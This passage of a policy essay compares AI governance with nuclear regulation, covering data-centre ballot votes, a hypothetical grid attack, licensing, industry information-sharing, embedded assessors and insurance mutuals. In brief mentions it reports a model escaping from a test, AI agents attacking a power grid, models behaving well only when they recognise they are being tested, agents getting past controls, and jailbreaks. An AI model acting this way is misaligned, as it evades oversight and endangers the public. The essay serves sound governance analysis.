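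**Organised opponents with a strong party behind them.** AI partly meets this condition in the United States. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after calling for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could meet to restrict them. The state's new Democratic senator, James Talarico, wants to end a tax exemption for data centres that may cost Texas $3.3 billion (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026).

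These voters were not mainly worried about rogue AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that they objected to electricity costs and the loss of local control. They also objected to pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). Politicians took up the danger of AI itself more recently. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) describes how alarm spread to both parties within two days in September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic. Some Democrats now want to pause advanced AI or ban superintelligence, but the companies expect the party to remain divided, Curi reports.

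The two groups of opponents could still unite. Italians voted in 1987 on narrow questions about sites and payments, and politicians used the result to end nuclear power in the country. But the American president opposes slowing AI, so the situation is closer to West Germany's after Chernobyl, when mass protests did not change national policy.

**Good substitutes.** Users of one AI model can switch to a rival model, but for many tasks the only alternative to AI is to have people do the work again, which becomes harder as companies reorganise around AI. A government should therefore find it much easier to shut down one model, or even one developer, than the whole industry.

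**Many chances to block a project.** How far AI meets this condition depends on which part of the technology opponents want to stop.

| | New data centres | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop them | Towns, states, courts, Congress | The developer or the federal government | Nobody can recall downloaded copies |
| How quickly | Months or years | Hours or days | – |
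| Example from 2026 | 40 of 41 local votes | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, switched off for 18 days | None |
| Closest nuclear equivalent | A planned reactor that needs a site | A working reactor | None |

Data centres are large, take a long time to build and need local approval, so their opponents can use many of the same methods as opponents of reactors. In June, 88 per cent of voters in Monterey Park, California, voted to ban data centres permanently, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Public opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, Fortune reports. That is a large sum even beside the $725 billion of annual spending, but the two can't be compared directly because a project's cost is spread over several years and many of these companies will build later or elsewhere.

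States can act on a larger scale than towns, but neither has stopped the boom in data centre construction. Maine's legislature voted to pause construction until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

Closed models can disappear much faster than any reactor. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*. One of them had been on the market for three days. The government could restore access just as easily, and did so 18 days after the order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

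The condition AI meets best is a pending decision. Congress already has three serious bills on frontier AI. In October, company executives thought regulation had no chance of passing yet, but they were trying to influence the plans that politicians would turn to after a disaster. The strongest plans before Congress in December were for licensing and oversight, so an accident would be more likely to bring those than a permanent halt.

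### A power cut traced to a frontier model

Axios' *The Big One* (2026) reports that the former defence secretary Leon Panetta fears AI will help adversaries get into sensitive systems faster and cut off the power. Suppose an attack in February 2027 cuts off electricity to four million Americans for three freezing days, and 80 people die. Two weeks later, investigators conclude that agents running on a closed American model found the flaws in the grid's software and carried out the attack.

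Investigators might not be able to blame a single model so clearly. Curi describes a recent theft of data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, in which the hacker allegedly used tools based on Chinese models, including DeepSeek. The hacker also used Anthropic's Claude Code to help find somewhere to sell the data. If the power cut involved several models from two countries, each developer could blame the others, and the public would have no obvious company to be angry with. An attack traced to one closed model is therefore among the most likely to produce a strong reaction.

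The reaction would also depend on whether someone had told the model to attack. If a criminal had tricked it, people might mostly blame the criminal, and the developer could promise better safeguards. If the model had escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, the attack would suggest that developers could not control their own systems, and people would have more reason to distrust every developer that ran similar tests.

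In the first few days, the developer would almost certainly switch the model off, or the government would order it to. Most customers would move to a rival. The government might want to stop the rivals' models too, until it knew whether they could do the same thing. But electricity companies would be urgently searching their own systems for similar flaws, and their best tools would be those same models. The government would probably let defenders keep using them, and would then have to decide who counts as a defender.

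Now suppose open-weight models are six months behind. By August, anyone could download a model able to carry out the same attack. Stopping American developers in February would not prevent this, because the open model would be catching up with a system that already existed. Electricity companies would have about six months to fix the flaws with or without a halt. A halt could, however, delay the next generation of models, which might find flaws that nobody had fixed. It might also slow the open-weight developers if they relied on copying new closed models.

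Investors would probably become more cautious. If the largest companies cut their $725 billion of annual capital spending by a fifth, they would still spend $580 billion. The cut would hurt chip makers and builders badly, but it would be far smaller than the collapse in reactor orders.

The attack could have a longer-lasting effect on where companies can build. Opponents of data centres already blame them for high electricity bills, and now they could blame the same industry for a deadly power cut. More towns and perhaps some states would ban new sites. This is the most plausible way for an AI incident to repeat the nuclear experience, with delays and rising costs gradually making projects less attractive. The attack would be only partly responsible, because voters were rejecting data centres before it happened.

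### Five ways the technology could change direction

A halt at the developer responsible is close to certain and could last for months. A halt to all American frontier development is much less likely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's pause after Three Mile Island was easier to impose because the agency already had the power to stop licensing. A similar pause for AI is possible if investigators find a dangerous fault in every developer's models. An attack like this has perhaps a one in twenty chance of stopping American frontier development for more than a year.

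Licensing is the most likely lasting change, because bills already exist and politicians could pass one without shutting anything down. Developers would have to satisfy a regulator before releasing a model, and perhaps before training it. This would resemble the American response to Three Mile Island. Licensing could slow AI considerably if reviews took years, as reactor reviews did in the 1970s, or have little effect if the regulator lacked the expertise to judge new models.

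The government might go further and take **control** of the most capable models. It could decide who may use them, put officials inside the companies or direct some of the research. A cyberattack on the power grid would make this more likely than most other incidents would, because defending the grid is a matter of national security. The Next Web reported that the June order to Anthropic was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models. State control might not slow development. Work could even speed up while shifting towards military and security uses, with the public knowing less about it.

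Strict rules could also leave fewer firms developing the technology. If compliance cost each developer $300 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $30 billion would spend 1 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $600 million would spend half. The developer responsible for the attack might not survive the lawsuits, and a larger competitor could buy what was left. Fewer firms would be easier to inspect, but the government would find it harder to let any one of them fail.

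Finally, AI development could move to **other countries**. Most reactor construction is now in China, but that shift took decades, and Chinese plants can't supply American customers. An American business that lost access to a closed model could switch to a downloaded Chinese one in days. A long halt in the United States alone might therefore change which models people use more than how much AI they use. Chips are the main limit on such a shift, because the countries that control their supply could restrict how many reach a rival.

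An attack frightening enough to stop American developers might also make their rivals more willing to negotiate. Hatz describes how the atomic bomb briefly made radical ideas respectable, including the 1946 Baruch Plan to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. But the Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China would have the same objection to any agreement that froze AI development while American companies were ahead.

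## Could AI developers police one another as nuclear operators do?

American reactor operators founded INPO only after an accident wrecked one of their reactors, but AI developers could organise before a disaster. They already share warnings through an industry body, and two of the leading companies have had outside assessors working inside them since autumn 2026. Bhardwaj argues in an October 2026 opinion article, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, that AI companies are hostages of one another and that the nuclear industry offers a blueprint for regulating themselves.

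AI companies are also hostages to one another through competition. Bhardwaj points out that when one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel they have to follow. A careless reactor operator could ruin a careful one by having an accident, but it could not take the other's customers by cutting corners, because most electricity companies served their own regions.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 and promised to share good practice, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 every member signed an agreement to exchange three kinds of information, described in the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. Members can share information about flaws in their models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards),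 about attackers, and about new abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

This resembles the warnings that INPO sends to reactor operators. A developer that discovers a jailbreak can alert its rivals before anyone tries it on their models. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* makes clear that the agreement is voluntary, and the Forum has no inspectors and cannot punish a member that withholds a warning. A May 2026 paper from the Forum also treats sharing with governments as voluntary. A developer may informally brief officials on whatever both sides find useful, which is different from a formal duty to report incidents.

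The Davis-Besse warning might not have reached Three Mile Island even under a voluntary agreement, because the manufacturer did not pass it on. INPO's inspectors can find such problems even when a company does not want to disclose them.

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would also use the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, calls this a strong first step. The arrangement shows that fierce rivals can cooperate, but each company was protecting its own property, which is much more attractive than telling competitors about its own failures.

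### Assessors inside the companies

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, was reviewing developers' safety claims well before it had staff working inside those companies. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. METR had access to a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public version. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its report along the lines the review described.

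METR also ran a pilot study of four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. METR stated that, except where the report said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers can't judge for themselves whether a redacted passage matters.

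The arrangements became closer in the autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

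Delays in reporting could matter a great deal for AI. A reactor runs for decades, so a report on it is still useful six months late, but an AI developer may have replaced the model by then.

| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | INPO staff and engineers from other operators | Nobody | Six METR staff | Four outside organisations |
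| Access | Plant data, then two weeks on site | What members choose to share | Much like an employee's | An agreed scope for each |
| Grades | 1 to 5 | None | None | None |
| Who sees the findings | Mainly chief executives and site managers | Mainly other members | The public | The public |
| What the company can hold back | Very little from INPO | Anything | Narrow redactions from the published report | Confidential information, and it can ask for delays |

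In some ways the assessors improve on INPO, because they don't work for a competitor and people outside the industry can read their findings. INPO's defenders doubt that staff would speak freely to inspectors who publish, and Anthropic and OpenAI are now more or less testing this.

However, the companies invited these assessors and could presumably stop inviting them. A reactor owner that left INPO would probably lose its insurance, but no insurer charges an AI developer more after a bad METR report, and no permanent American regulator can shut a developer down because of one. The assessors also lack INPO's way of spreading good practice. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may notice that one has solved a problem the other still has, but confidentiality would probably stop it from passing on the details.

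AI developers most lack the pressure that nuclear chief executives put on one another at INPO's private meetings. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman do respond to each other. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called for the industry to slow down and Altman backed the plan. But if Altman learned that Anthropic had received a bad grade, he might see a chance to win its customers.

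### Trout's insurance mandate

Insurance could supply some of the missing pressure. Trout proposes that the government require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, in a way that pushes them to form a single insurer, ideally a mutual that they own, like NEIL.

Insurance can also make accidents more likely. A company that expects someone else to pay for the damage has less reason to prevent it, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer reduces harm only if its efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this effect. It can charge risky customers more, make them bear part of each loss, monitor them and refuse to cover those that ignore its standards. Trout adds that some insurers also fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws.

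The details of the mandate are meant to strengthen these efforts:

- It would cover catastrophic losses that ordinary policies exclude, and leave out routine ones, which developers already have commercial reasons to prevent.
- One specialised insurer would cover all the leading developers. Competing insurers might win business by charging too little or asking few questions.
- A developer could not meet the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that it owns alone, because it would then be assessing its own risk.

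Trout thinks this would work best if developers were liable for such losses even without proof of fault. He does not expect the right kind of insurer to appear unless the government intervenes, and he considers a broad mandate for everyday harms the worse option.

The mutual is partly meant to solve a free-rider problem. Suppose a $100 million research programme would prevent disasters that cost five developers an average of $60 million each. Together they would save $300 million, but a developer that paid for the research alone would lose $40 million, so none would. Each would prefer to let the other four pay. A mutual could take $20 million from each developer's premiums, and each would be $40 million better off.

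The other problem is the "unilateralist's curse": when each developer can release a model on its own, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Suppose a new kind of model is unsafe to release, and each of the five developers has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If a release needed the agreement of three of the five, the chance would fall to about 6 per cent.

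The optimistic developer would have to convince a mutual insurer, partly owned by its rivals, that its model was safe, though the mutual would not hold a vote on every model. Those rivals would have good reason to ask hard questions because they would share the cost of any claim. If all the developers relied on the same flawed tests, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the benefit would be smaller than in the example. Rivals might also call a model dangerous because it was better than theirs, so the insurer's staff would need some independence from its owners.

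Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, so he has a professional interest in AI insurance succeeding. But the company did not fund his research, and a mutual owned by the developers would not necessarily bring it any business.

### Can anyone price an AI catastrophe?

Insurers set premiums by estimating how often a loss will happen and how large it will be. Tran (2026) points out in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that this works best where the victims and losses are easy to identify. Some large insurers are trying out cover for chatbots that state falsehoods. But nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is or how much damage it would do. Even for nuclear accidents, which are better understood, private insurers cover only part of the loss, and governments often have to back them.

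Trout could reply that insurers judged the risk of a meltdown better than the American government did. But those insurers could draw on hundreds of combined years of reactor operation, and a reactor changes little from one year to the next. An AI developer's record with its last model is a much weaker guide to the next one.

This objection applies less to a mutual than to an ordinary insurer, because a mutual that charges too little can ask its members for more. It therefore mainly needs to know which members are riskier than the others. A more serious problem is that the members might be unable to pay. After a meltdown, the other reactor owners could go on selling electricity, but an AI disaster might frighten customers and investors away from every developer just when the mutual needed to collect from them.

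Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two insurance scholars whom Trout cites, use the precedent of cybersecurity to argue that liability and insurance will improve AI safety only to a limited extent. Trout also acknowledges that critics have found insurers who rewarded box-ticking or even encouraged customers to hide information. But an insurer with thousands of customers can't afford to examine each one closely, whereas one that covers five developers could keep engineers at all of them. The failures in cybersecurity are therefore better evidence against a broad insurance mandate than against Trout's.

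I see the risk of capture more as a reason to limit the mutual's powers than as a reason to reject it. If developers needed its approval to operate, the largest could write standards that suited their own methods and kept newcomers out. Trout also considers the objection that insurance might lead politicians to regulate less, as INPO's work led the NRC to cut some inspections.

### Why AI developers are harder to organise

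Reactor operators had little to lose by letting one another's engineers inspect their plants, but a Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI might learn training methods worth billions of dollars. Outside assessors are a sensible substitute, although few have run projects as large as those they inspect.

Competition law is another obstacle, as it was for the oil companies after Deepwater Horizon. Warning a rival about a jailbreak is unlikely to violate it. An agreement to release models more slowly is much riskier, because companies could use it to keep prices high and delay new competitors. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the large AI companies' request for an exemption "a ruse", though they accept that some safety talks should go ahead and suggest how to structure them. Work like INPO's mostly carries less legal risk, because INPO sets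 standards and grades plants but doesn't decide how much electricity they produce.

Some important developers would also stay outside an industry group. Every company that runs an American reactor belongs to INPO. But the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and the Forum's members are cooperating partly to stop such companies from copying their models. If membership made American models slower or more expensive, some customers would switch to Chinese ones. A disaster involving an outsider's model could still damage the members' reputation, as Chernobyl damaged the reputation of operators who had never run a similar reactor. Tran adds that a national insurance scheme would struggle with harm that crosses borders, because the victims, the developer and the company using the model may be subject to different laws.

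Perhaps the hardest problem is deciding what to grade. INPO could track emergency shutdowns and workers' radiation doses. AI developers have no agreed equivalent, and a model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Developers could start by grading their operations, such as how often agents get past controls and how quickly staff stop them. This would be easier to measure than whether a model has good intentions. But a good score would not guarantee safety, as the corrosion at Davis-Besse showed.

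### Should the government do it instead?

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major models, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic. In the passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wants AI companies to operate "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He thinks the debate should go beyond "specific rules or new laws" to the culture inside the companies. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, instead presented the essay as a call for regulation.

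According to Robinson, OpenAI works by trial and error, which guarantees regular failures, and those failures are growing as its models become more capable. He never met a colleague there who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. INPO's founders dealt with a similar weakness by hiring an admiral from the nuclear navy to run the organisation.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. There is some evidence for this, since Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved a version of Astra that same week after it failed its safety tests. But 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a sensational article on a Chinese financial news site, gives an account of Robinson's essay in which OpenAI was slow to stop a training run. According to this account, a monitor raised the alarm after OpenAI had tightened its security following the Hugging Face break-in, and staff took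 two and a half hours to stop the run, far longer than the new procedure allowed. If the account is right, OpenAI had a sensible rule but didn't follow it, and outside inspectors are meant to catch that kind of failure.

Robinson concludes that much of the pressure for safety has to come "from outside the company", whether from a regulator, an insurer or the courts. Before companies build much more powerful models, he also wants a new science that can ensure models behave safely when nobody is watching. INPO didn't need a new science, because the nuclear industry mostly knew how to run a reactor well and INPO could make the worst operators copy the best. If no developer yet knows how to control a much more capable model, neither peer inspectors nor a government agency can spread the right practice, and the most useful thing either could do is make companies wait before building one.

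The case for relying on the government is strongest when a company refuses to cooperate, because only the government can bind developers that never joined the industry's self-policing group or shut down one that ignores every warning. The safety pledge that AI executives signed with President Trump around the time Robinson resigned was not binding. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

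INPO's history gives little support for relying on either a regulator or peer pressure alone. The NRC worked without INPO from 1975 to 1979, and it failed to act on the warning from Davis-Besse. INPO has always worked alongside the NRC and needed its help at Peach Bottom, so the American nuclear industry has never tested peer pressure alone. The voluntary scheme for investment banks that ended in 2008 is a discouraging precedent.

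Reactor operators began to inspect one another when a regulator could already close their plants, but AI developers have let in assessors before Congress has created a regulator for AI. If Congress creates one, the agency will need years to hire enough people who understand frontier models. In the meantime, it could require every leading developer to admit assessors, forbid companies to dismiss assessors for a critical report, and read the assessors' findings without redactions. The assessors would then have some of the backing that made INPO hard to ignore.
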